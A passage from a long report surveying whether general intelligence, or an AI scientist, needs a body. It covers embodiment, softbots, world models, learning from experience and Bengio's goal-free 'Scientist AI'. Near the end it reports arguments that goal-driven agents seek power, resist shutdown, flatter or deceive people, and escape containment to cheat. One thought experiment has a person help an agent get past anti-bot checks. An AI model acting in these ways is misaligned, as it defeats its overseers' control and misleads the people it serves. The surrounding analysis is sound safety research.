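Language models pose another problem for the argument because they became fluent without passing through any of the earlier stages. A defender of Brooks could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so acquired the results of evolution indirectly. That may be true, but the machine itself could still do without a body even if the people who wrote the text needed theirs.

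### From insects to abstract thought

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, accepted that a machine could do a surprising amount without concepts. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can try a piece and see whether it fits, and a correct piece never causes trouble later, so the puzzle itself guides each move. Kirsh doubted that this could work for most of what people do. Having a concept, in his sense, means being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. He listed five kinds of activity that seem to require this:

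- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events that one cannot yet perceive
- understanding a situation from an objective viewpoint, for instance to follow a recipe or take advice
- solving problems, such as how to fit a new pot into a full refrigerator
- creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of language

A host making tea for guests can rely on direct perception to pour and stir, but first has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring, and arrange them on a tray so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour. The host can't see all the information this requires, because some of it concerns what will happen later.

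Generalisation is another problem. A robot that recognises a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny circle has learned nothing about picking up a coffee cup. It needs a more abstract description that covers both objects, and building such descriptions is what Kirsh meant by representation. Similarly, a repairman has to reason about how a radio works when the usual fixes fail.

These activities look a lot like science, where a researcher plans for results that do not exist yet and applies ideas from one case to another. Kirsh's objection is therefore serious for Brooks's method. It removes the reason for expecting insect-like robots to lead to abstract thought, and with it much of Brooks's evidence for his hypothesis. It isn't an objection to bodies as such, because a robot could have both a body and concepts.

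### Legs that need no controller

A body can do some of the work that a controller would otherwise have to do. A clear example is the walking machine described in *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990), which was essentially two stiff legs with curved feet, joined at the hip. When McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp that dropped 2.5 centimetres per metre, it settled into a steady walk at 0.46 metres per second. Gravity and inertia produced the whole walking pattern, with no motor driving the steps and no computer timing them. However, a stiff leg needs some separate arrangement to keep its foot from catching on the ground as it swings.

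To explain why the walk is steady, McGeer starts with a rimless wagon wheel that rolls down a slope on its spokes. The wheel loses a fixed fraction of its energy at each impact and gains a fixed amount from the slope between impacts. Suppose it loses a fifth and gains 10 units. A wheel that reaches an impact with 50 units keeps 40 and gains 10, so it is back at 50 by the next impact. A wheel that arrives with 100 units will have 90 at the next impact, then 82, then about 76. Its energy keeps falling towards 50, so the wheel approaches a steady speed without anything measuring that speed.

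The walking machine adds a swinging leg. While the standing leg rolls forward on its curved foot like part of a wheel, the other swings like a pendulum and lands in time to take over. In the idealised version, a step takes about 0.65 of the pendulum's full period, whatever distance it covers, so the build of the leg sets the rhythm. McGeer calculated that a disturbance to his machine's speed shrinks to about 70 per cent of its size with every step, which leaves less than 3 per cent of it after ten steps.

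A passive-dynamic walker needs a slope to keep moving. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that use small power sources in place of the slope, so they can walk on level ground. They needed less control and less energy than other powered walking robots. According to Machine Design's *They walk like men*, the one from Cornell University used about as much energy as a human walker, relative to its weight and the distance walked. The Cornell researchers estimated that Honda's Asimo, which controlled the angle of every joint at all times, used at least ten times as much as a human. But a body suited to one gait does little else well, and *Control based on passive dynamic walking* (Bhounsule, 2017) lists stability, robustness and versatility as the weak points of these robots.

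Passive walkers are good evidence that the right body makes some tasks much easier. But planning an experiment, unlike walking, has no obvious equivalent of a well-shaped leg. McGeer's equations also predicted the gait fairly well, so a computer without a body can work out the same pattern, though it has to calculate what the walker's legs produce mechanically. Reducing calculation is a practical reason to use a body in robots, but it isn't evidence about whether thinking needs one.

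### Abstract concepts and bodily ones

Anderson's (2003) survey *Embodied Cognition: A Field Guide* connects the body to thinking more directly. It discusses an idea developed by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones. For example, people talk about a purpose as if it were a destination, so a project can go off course or reach a dead end. The comparison also guides reasoning, because someone who knows what to do about a blocked road will look for a way around a blocked project. On this account, people's understanding of purposes depends on what they know from moving around.

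Kadambi and colleagues cite research consistent with this view, which found that words such as "grasp" and "run" engage brain circuits connected with the movements they describe. They also give the example of a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" Another guest understands this as a request, knows where the salt is in relation to her own body, and prepares the movement needed to pass it. They think a model without a body has none of this to draw on.

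Even if humans acquire abstract concepts this way, other learners might acquire them differently. Many children learn to count on their fingers, but an adult who loses the use of her hands can still do arithmetic. The activity in the brain's circuits for movement might also be a result of understanding a word rather than part of understanding it. How much of the body a learner needs is partly an empirical question, and studies of blind people and of people born without limbs can help answer it.

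Chemero argues in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that language models differ from human cognition because they are not embodied. He thinks a science of cognition has to study humans as social animals with bodies, living in material and technological surroundings. This is a strong objection to treating a language model as a theory of the human mind, but a much weaker reason to doubt what such a model could do, because two systems can work differently and produce the same results, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch do.

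*A Call for Embodied AI* (2024), by Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, is an engineering proposal. It presents embodied AI as the next fundamental step towards artificial general intelligence and describes an agent with perception, action, memory and learning, in contrast to models that learn once from a fixed collection of data. Because the proposal concerns research strategy, the results of rival strategies are evidence for or against it. Robots are expensive and gather experience only in real time, while text is available in bulk. A language-model agent can also have versions of all four components without a physical body.

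### The hypothesis that a body is necessary

The most direct recent statement that general intelligence requires a body is in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop in August 2025. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise there that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their first reason is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They also define intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex and changing environment. Many animals are intelligent by that definition, and Fellous and colleagues see a continuous line from the behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to that of humans.

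They also describe what a body would contribute. An agent that explores for itself learns what its actions do and receives rewards and punishments that matter to it. Because signals take time to travel from sensor to muscle, it has to predict what will happen next, so it may develop a model of its surroundings and itself. It also adapts on many timescales, from reflexes to long-term memory. This argument is more convincing than the appeal to known examples because it identifies abilities that a text-only model lacks.

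The argument that intelligence needs a body because every known intelligent being has one is weak. All animals have bodies, so every intelligent animal would have one whether or not intelligence required it. The observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't support one over the other. Every known intelligent being also consists of cells, but few people would conclude from this alone that intelligence requires cells.

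The argument also depends partly on the definition of intelligence. A definition that mentions survival and reproduction comes close to assuming that intelligence needs a body, because an organism cannot survive and reproduce without one. Reproduction is irrelevant if the standard is what a human scientist can do. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. But the distinction would not matter to patients if a simulated scientist found a real cure for their disease.

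Their hypothesis is also less demanding than it sounds, because what this report calls virtual embodiment would satisfy it. They count simulated systems as embodied as long as they are autonomous, exchange signals with an environment through sensors and actuators, and keep an identity over time. Their position is therefore fairly close to that of Ma and Narayanan, who argue, in reply to the embodied view, that intelligence needs grounding but not a body.

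### Giving a model hunger

Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, the interaction with the outside world that robots also have, from internal embodiment, which they think AI researchers have neglected. Internal embodiment includes interoception, the sensing of bodily states such as hunger and temperature, and homeostasis, the processes that keep those states within a safe range. If blood sugar rises too far, for instance, the body lowers it. Kadambi and colleagues regard these internal signals as a different kind of data from sights and sounds. The brain has little room for error about the body's temperature, whereas a person can survive a wrong guess about the colour of a wall.

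Some researchers propose that developers give models persistent internal states to monitor and regulate, which they call a requirement for human-level generalisation. Some evidence comes from small studies in which neural networks became more efficient and performed better when they learned to predict their own internal representations while also learning to classify things. Other evidence comes from simulated agents that learned by reward and helped one another only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's need affected the other.

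Kadambi and colleagues also point to failures of perception. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots of light placed on its joints. When the researchers slightly rotated such a picture, a model described the dots as a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, did better than its predecessor, but small rotations could still cause errors.

More training on rotated figures might fix that failure, so it doesn't show that the model needed hunger. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect better training and design to overcome such limitations. The studies of networks and simulated agents are more relevant, but the benefit in those studies came from variables in a program. A laboratory system could likewise benefit from monitoring its own power supply and temperature, without flesh or moving parts. The proposal makes a good case for self-monitoring, but a machine can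 monitor itself without a body like an animal's.

### Only a living body

Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, thinks that neither a robot nor a simulated stomach would help. His position belongs to a tradition that begins with autopoiesis, or self-manufacture, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. Enactivists in this tradition trace cognition back to the way an organism keeps itself alive. A cell produces itself by making its own proteins and fats, maintaining the conditions in which those parts can fold and fit together, and controlling what passes through its membrane.

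The argument from there to AI has four steps:

1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. Only a natural agent can do this, because its first goal, to go on existing, comes from nobody else.
3. Natural agency depends on self-manufacture.
4. A program does not manufacture itself. People supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on.

Jaeger concludes that no program can have general intelligence. He accepts that programs may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks, but he calls this mimicry. He predicts that if anyone creates a general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no clear definition, whereas programs operate in a "small world" of well-defined data. He therefore thinks programs cannot handle ambiguity,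 use common sense, or find new ways to represent knowledge.

These last predictions are the easiest to test, and the evidence has largely gone against them. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models have passed common-sense tests that researchers designed to be especially hard for them. The models can also explain jokes, though with some limitations. Jaeger could answer that this is still mimicry, but if no performance could count as handling ambiguity, the claim no longer predicts what a program will be unable to do.

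Barandiaran and Almendros share much of Jaeger's starting point but draw a more careful conclusion. They deny that a language model is an autonomous agent, since it doesn't produce itself as a cell does. But they think dismissing such models as mere statistics overlooks their usefulness and their dangers. They call the model an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes of its own.

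Even if a machine's goals come from its designers, it might still be able to do a scientist's work. A doctoral student whose supervisor chose her research question and whose salary comes from a grant can still do science. It may also be wrong to contrast an organism's own goals with those given to a machine, because natural selection gave organisms their drive to survive much as designers give a program its objective. Jaeger would reply that the organism now maintains this goal by its own activity. That is a real difference in where goals come from, but it would take a further argument to show that it leads to a difference in ability.

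The best candidate for that argument concerns relevance. A scientist faces more questions than she could ever investigate, and on the enactivist view things matter to her because she has a life to maintain. A machine with nothing at stake might have no basis for preferring an important question to a trivial one. Bennett and Maruyama addressed this difficulty by having the designer supply a standard, but an enactivist would doubt that any fixed standard could cover situations the designer never imagined. Self-maintenance could only be part of the answer, though, because even a bacterium maintains itself, and people who choose good research questions also rely on training, colleagues and knowledge of what others have tried.

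## The view that experience is enough without a body

Brooks wanted agents that could deal with a real and changing world, and he concluded that they had to be robots. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington wanted the same kind of agent but disagreed that it had to be a robot. In *Intelligence without Robots* he argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, since an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Several later researchers similarly think that text alone is too little and that an agent needs experience of an environment, but not that it needs a body.

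### Robots made of software

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes a "softbot", or software robot, named Rodney. It worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Its effectors were commands that change something, such as renaming a file, and its sensors were commands that only report information, such as listing the files in a directory. A user could tell Rodney to wait until midnight and then compress every file over 10 megabytes that had not changed for more than a week.

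Rodney could not hold a complete model of its environment, which was too large and kept changing as other users logged in and renamed or deleted files. Its planner therefore treated each statement as true, false or unknown. It also carried out some steps of a plan before working out the rest, so that it could use what it found. If a step failed, it went back and tried another option.

The planner also had to distinguish observing something from changing it. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file named "core-dump" and delete it. If the planner's goal were only that some file have that name, it could rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump" and then delete it. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out, which Rodney had to achieve by observation alone. They regard software environments as real, unlike simulations of physical ones, and this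 example supports their view because the user would have lost real work.

In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) extended the idea to a softbot that used email and file transfer as effectors and early internet search services as sensors. A language-model agent with a terminal and a browser is the same kind of system with a far more capable planner.

Etzioni preferred software mostly for practical reasons. Researchers could save money and avoid problems he considered peripheral, such as noisy sensors and the representation of liquids and shapes. But those problems are important in a chemist's work, so softbots leave open whether an agent without a body could do everything a scientist does.

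### Four properties, three of which need grounding

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make a claim about intelligence in general. They collected five established definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI, and argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five. They then consider whether each property requires grounding, the connection between symbols and things outside the symbol system, and whether it requires a body:

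1. Motivation requires grounding. An agent with a goal has to prefer some situations to others, but a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer "the patient recovered" to "the patient died". It can only rate one as more probable. The preference has to come from something outside the symbols, which could be a bank balance or the score in a game, so no body is necessary.
2. Prediction requires neither. Language models predict text very well from its statistical patterns alone.
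3. Understanding causes requires grounding, because the agent has to act and see what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. A program that runs commands and reads the results can do this.
4. Learning from experience requires grounding, because the agent has to tell good results from bad ones. It also needs a method of improving, and programs without bodies have used trial and error to reach superhuman play in chess and Go.

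Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding, because prediction alone cannot meet any of the five definitions. They also conclude that it doesn't require a body, since none of the four properties requires one.

Ma and Narayanan also answer the enactivists, who trace intelligence back to the struggle to stay alive. They argue that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a rich and changing environment, and that a digital agent with an equally demanding goal would need as much intelligence. Jaeger would object that somebody else gave the agent that goal. Ma and Narayanan accept this, since they allow that a program that only follows instructions could be intelligent.

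In one thought experiment, a language-model agent operates on the internet, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs, work out which pays best, and do more of that. A cooperative human transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets past tests that block bots, but contributes no ideas. This person helps the agent as a technician would help an AI that directs laboratory work. The thought experiment doesn't establish that any agent could succeed.

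### Whether the definition decides the answer

Ma and Narayanan argue against the claim that a body is necessary, but they expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to build. They think a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, but that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only tractable way. They therefore have little quarrel with people who recommend robots as the practical route to machine intelligence.

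Even so, the conclusion depends heavily on the definition. Ma and Narayanan treat intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment doesn't have to understand physical objects. This definition rules out from the start the view that such understanding is part of intelligence. A human scientist usually needs this understanding, if only to know that a full flask will spill when it tips.

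The four properties are also listed without a required level. A chess program that learns by trial and error has all four within chess, since it has a goal, predicts its opponent's replies, learns what its moves lead to and improves with practice, but it doesn't match human intellect. One of the five definitions, by Legg and Hutter, requires success "in a wide range of environments", and this breadth is missing from the list of properties. Even if each property can be found in some agent without a body, it doesn't follow that a single such agent could have all four at a scientist's level. The argument is more useful as a challenge to people who think a body is necessary, who have to name an ability that a scientist needs and explain why only a body could provide it.

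### Learning from consequences

Ma and Narayanan count people's ratings of a model's answers as a form of grounding. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, consider such ratings far too weak. David Silver formerly led Google DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to maximise a reward), and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding that field. They argue that a model can learn to do much of what people can do from human text, but that imitation alone is unlikely to take it far beyond them. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, and describe four changes this would involve.

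The first is that an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice as it learned what worked. It could also accept a step that did no good at first but helped later.

The agent's actions and observations would also go beyond conversation. It could run code, operate a computer as a person does, monitor environmental sensors, steer a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

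Rewards would come from what happens in the environment. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone has baked it, whereas a person who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is describing a consequence. An agent that learns only from the expert's ratings cannot discover a good recipe that the expert undervalues. Users could still set the goals. If a user asked for help with fitness, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the combination could be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction.

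Finally, the agent would plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, the health assistant would predict how it might affect the user's heart rate and sleep. It would then compare the prediction with what happened and correct the model. Silver and Sutton think an agent that reasons only as people do will inherit their mistakes. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed observations and experiments to learn otherwise.

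When an agent learns from experience, its actions affect the data it learns from, so a better agent can generate more informative data. In ordinary training on text, the model's predictions don't change the next word in the document. Silver and Sutton's best example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

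AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can add to human data, but a proof checker gives quick and reliable feedback, whereas a drug trial takes months or years and may have an ambiguous result. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this delay and suggest it could slow AI's self-improvement. Their historical argument also has a gap. It shows that science as a whole needed experiments, but an individual scientist can learn from other people's.

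This proposal doesn't require a body. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that a machine that learns from experience could be a robot or "could live entirely on the internet", for example by learning to route data better. The distinction between having a body and lacking one is less clear in a laboratory. An agent that controls a robotic arm and reads its sensors has something very like a body while it is connected, even if other programs also use the arm.

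### What Silver and Sutton did next

Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, also invested. By September Silver had recruited six senior colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

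Huang and Lin give an investor's view of the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, without first learning from human data or imitating people. This is more radical than the 2025 essay, which treated the human proofs AlphaProof learned from as a useful start. They write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", which suggests an artificial environment.

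Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). They hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton's 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture* outlines the design. The agent plans with a world model, and all its parts keep learning. The system tunes a separate learning rate for each adjustable number, and the agent keeps forming new abstractions from its experience.

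Sutton's main complaint about language models is that their parameters stay fixed while people use them. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed said he had no objection to training a model on text first, as long as it kept learning afterwards. He also named Cursor as an exception to the complaint. The company updates its code-completion model using data from its many users, but it does so in batches for everyone at once, so one person can't teach the model something specific.

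### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants machines to learn a world model by watching. He accepts that language models are useful, especially for writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News, *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). His reasons are that they lack grounding in reality and lasting memory. Both objections are stronger against a text-only model than against an agent that uses tools and keeps notes.

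LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. Imagine a video of a beaker sliding towards the edge of a bench. A model that predicts pixels has to guess the shape of every splash and reflection, most of which nobody could predict. JEPA only has to predict a summary of the scene, such as that the beaker will fall and the liquid will spill. In outline, training works as follows:

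1. A network called an encoder turns the frames so far into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder does the same for the frames that come next.
3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first.
4. The training program adjusts the networks to bring the estimate closer to the actual list.

Unpredictable details only add to the error, so the encoder learns to leave them out. But it could leave out too much and produce the same list for every scene, in which case the predictions would be perfect but useless. Designers therefore have to add something to training to prevent this.

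If the predictor also receives a proposed action, an agent can use it to plan. A robot arm could compare the predicted results of pushing the beaker, grasping it or doing nothing, and pick the action whose result is closest to its goal. It would then look at the bench again and repeat the process. The agent plans in the same summary form, so it doesn't have to generate a video of each possible future.

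LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, when it had no product, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The best-documented result is VL-JEPA, a model relating images to language that LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him published in December 2025. With 1.6 billion parameters, it reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, and it needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This result shows a gain in efficiency but doesn't show that the model can plan or do science. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found that current models were still brittle.

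AMI Labs also presents its approach less combatively than LeCun does. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* notes that the company now describes world models as a complement to language models, for tasks that involve video and three-dimensional space.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, co-founded World Labs to develop world models that generate three-dimensional scenes a user can explore. These models therefore have to fill in much of the visible detail that JEPA leaves out. LeMagIT reports that the company aimed its first product at creative workers and architects, while AMI Labs is concentrating on industry. In November 2026 World Labs released its Atlas system to developers, according to a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO*. Software agents and robots could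 also practise in scenes of this kind.

A model can learn from video without having a body or acting. LeCun's programme therefore requires less than Sutton's, in which the agent must act and learn from the results. Researchers disagree about whether watching is enough to learn what causes what.

### What a simulation leaves out

An artificial environment contains only what its makers or its training data put there. Sutton said in the Sequoia Capital podcast that the world is infinitely complex and "any simulation of it is microscopic". A simulated drone's motors, for instance, may lack the friction and wear of real ones. Simulating what other people are thinking is harder still. Silver and Sutton had already acknowledged that the agents that mastered board games and video games never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world.

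This objection rests on the big world hypothesis, which *The World Is Bigger!* formalises. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed's version holds that on many real problems, an agent could not represent the best possible behaviour even with unlimited data. Practice in a simulator therefore can't fully prepare an agent.

However, a simulation can produce results its makers did not foresee, because they specify only its rules. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. A simulator could similarly help an artificial scientist discover unexpected consequences of known physical laws, but it could not reveal that the laws themselves were wrong. In a simulation built on Newton's laws, Mercury would always move as those laws predict. Astronomers found that the real planet deviates slightly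 from that orbit, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained why.

Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, raised self-driving cars as a counter-example, since some newer companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adapt them to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build each simulator, find where it differed from reality and fix it. The cars show that simulation can work for a valuable problem, but people still do the part that most resembles science, which is noticing that a model is wrong and finding out why.

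Javed thinks agents should do this part themselves. He wants each agent to learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can correct the simulator whenever a prediction fails. This would answer the objection as long as the agent has access to the real environment. A world model that learns only from a fixed collection of videos has no such access, and will be unreliable about whatever the videos don't show.

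Others hope to build better artificial environments. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) call for one much larger than the agent, to test whether the agent keeps the right information and discards the rest. That would be a good test of continual learning, but a simulator too big for an agent to memorise can still misrepresent the real world, including its chemistry.

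Ma and Narayanan call the limits of digital environments practical, not theoretical. They cite the sampling theorem, which implies, for example, that a computer can reconstruct a sound with no frequencies above 20,000 hertz from a little over 40,000 measurements a second. But the theorem is about recording a signal that already exists, while a simulator has to produce the right signal for an experiment nobody has done.

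Sutton extends his criticism to synthetic data, the artificial training examples that developers use because they are running short of human text. He considers them "a big mistake", partly because people still have to decide which examples are worth generating. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* sets out the evidence on both sides. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic examples replace human data, but not when they supplement it. Microsoft trained a successful model, Phi-4, on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. Sutton's criticism is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

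The objection to simulation doesn't apply to Etzioni's softbots or their successors, because the files, markets and messages they work with are real. An agent that misunderstands them will get a real error or complaint. But an agent that works only on the internet learns about chemicals and cells from other people's measurements, unless somebody connects it to an instrument.

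## The view that neither a body nor agency is needed

Etzioni, Silver and Sutton dropped the requirement for a body but kept the one for agency. Others think an intelligent system could do without both. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, argues that a mind could think without ever having sensed or acted. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who won the Turing Award, argues that a machine could do science without having goals. Neither claim implies the other, since a being without senses could still have goals, and a system with many cameras could lack them.

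### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the claim that genuine thought requires senses. Many critics of language models rely on this claim when they argue that the models cannot think because they have no senses. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has no mental images and has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The idea resembles the "floating man" imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch, and Avicenna thought he would still be sure that he existed. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man could see if somebody uncovered his eyes.

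Chalmers imagines a machine that has no inputs, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and he holds that what is conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or movement. Each theory has a weak version, on which some thoughts depend on these things, and a strong version, on which all thoughts do. The weak versions are plausible, since fully understanding "red" may well require having seen red. Only the strong versions would rule out the machine, and Chalmers finds little support for them, because the concept "two" doesn't seem to depend on any of these things.

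A pure thinker's thoughts would still have limits. Chalmers also considers a version that can read and write text, which is closer to a language model:

| Subject of the thought | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic, its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Laws relating unknown quantities | Yes, but mostly as speculation | Yes, and it can learn from people which laws they accept |
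| Barack Obama, water | Only by description, such as "the thing that causes this thought" | Yes, because the words come from people who are connected to the things |
| Red, pain, loudness | Only in part | Only in part |
| Dancing, riding a bicycle | In theory, without the practical knowledge | In theory, without the practical knowledge |

Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, since they might fail to for some other reason, such as a lack of consciousness. He also accepts that someone might discover a hidden feature of human thought that depends on the senses. A machine without that feature would only be "schminking", but he considers schminking about as good as thinking. This is a strong reply where science is concerned, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether the machine reached it by thinking or schminking.

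The lack of senses also seems to matter little for tasks that people set in words. Chalmers notes that when OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to process images, the two versions got similar scores on exams such as those for law school. Experiments are different, because a pure thinker could suppose that some quantities obey a law but could hardly find out whether they do, except perhaps by studying its own thoughts. Chalmers's argument therefore supports the possibility of a mathematician without senses much more than that of a chemist without them. It does little to challenge Bennett and Maruyama's requirement that a scientist must act.

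### Whether current systems already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels.

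In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, readers quote Chen and colleagues' answer to the objection that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues think people demand a body only of machines. Most people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

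One reader, Daniel Story, objected that the definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, so leaving that out needs a justification. Another, Will Conner, replied that the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He added that people who insist on embodiment often care about feedback from the environment, which doesn't require human limbs. Hawking is also a weak example because he grew up able to walk and use his hands. His case shows that a mind can continue to do physics with very little movement, but not that it could have developed without any.

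Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, take the opposite view. They say that language, together with embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, made symphonies and scientific theories possible. Of these, they think today's chatbots lack only embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Their argument has the same weakness as Fellous and colleagues' appeal to known intelligent beings, because every composer and physicist so far has had a body.

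Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Conner objects that general intelligence may include forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, which an oracle never does. Bengio wants to build a system much like this oracle and use it for science.

### A scientist without goals

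Bengio's main reason is safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain power and to preserve itself, since it can't achieve the goal if somebody switches it off. Developers can also give a system goals by accident. A model trained to imitate human text imitates people who have goals, and a model rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched cyber attacks.

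In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, "affordances" (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They think a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence, very limited affordances and no goals. Their definition of agency is stricter than the one that requires only a loop of actions and inputs, which a thermostat has.

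Scientist AI has two parts:

- The **world model** proposes theories about what causes what. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and, as in AIXI, by how short it is. The world model keeps every plausible theory instead of choosing the best one.
- The **inference machine** answers questions with probabilities, by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. The exact average would take far too much computation, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly by practising on examples that the world model generates.

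Bengio and colleagues expect this division to reduce the amount of data a system needs. Playing Go well takes a large neural network, for example, but the rules are short, and they can generate as many games as the network needs for training. Similarly, a few well-chosen experiments might be enough to identify a physical law, which the system could then use to generate its own practice problems.

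Averaging also guards against overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts that a drug is harmless and the other predicts that it will kill one patient in five. A system that settled on the first theory would report no risk, whereas averaging the two predictions gives a 10 per cent risk of death.

The system also distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X". It treats a sentence in its data as evidence only that someone wrote it, then estimates whether the sentence is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why they wrote it. This is close to Machery's idea of relying on a report without trusting it. Finally, the system keeps no memory between questions, which makes pursuing a plan harder.

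### Choosing between two experiments

To propose an experiment, Scientist AI would estimate how much the result would reduce its uncertainty about the competing theories, a quantity called the expected information gain. People would then perform or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data.

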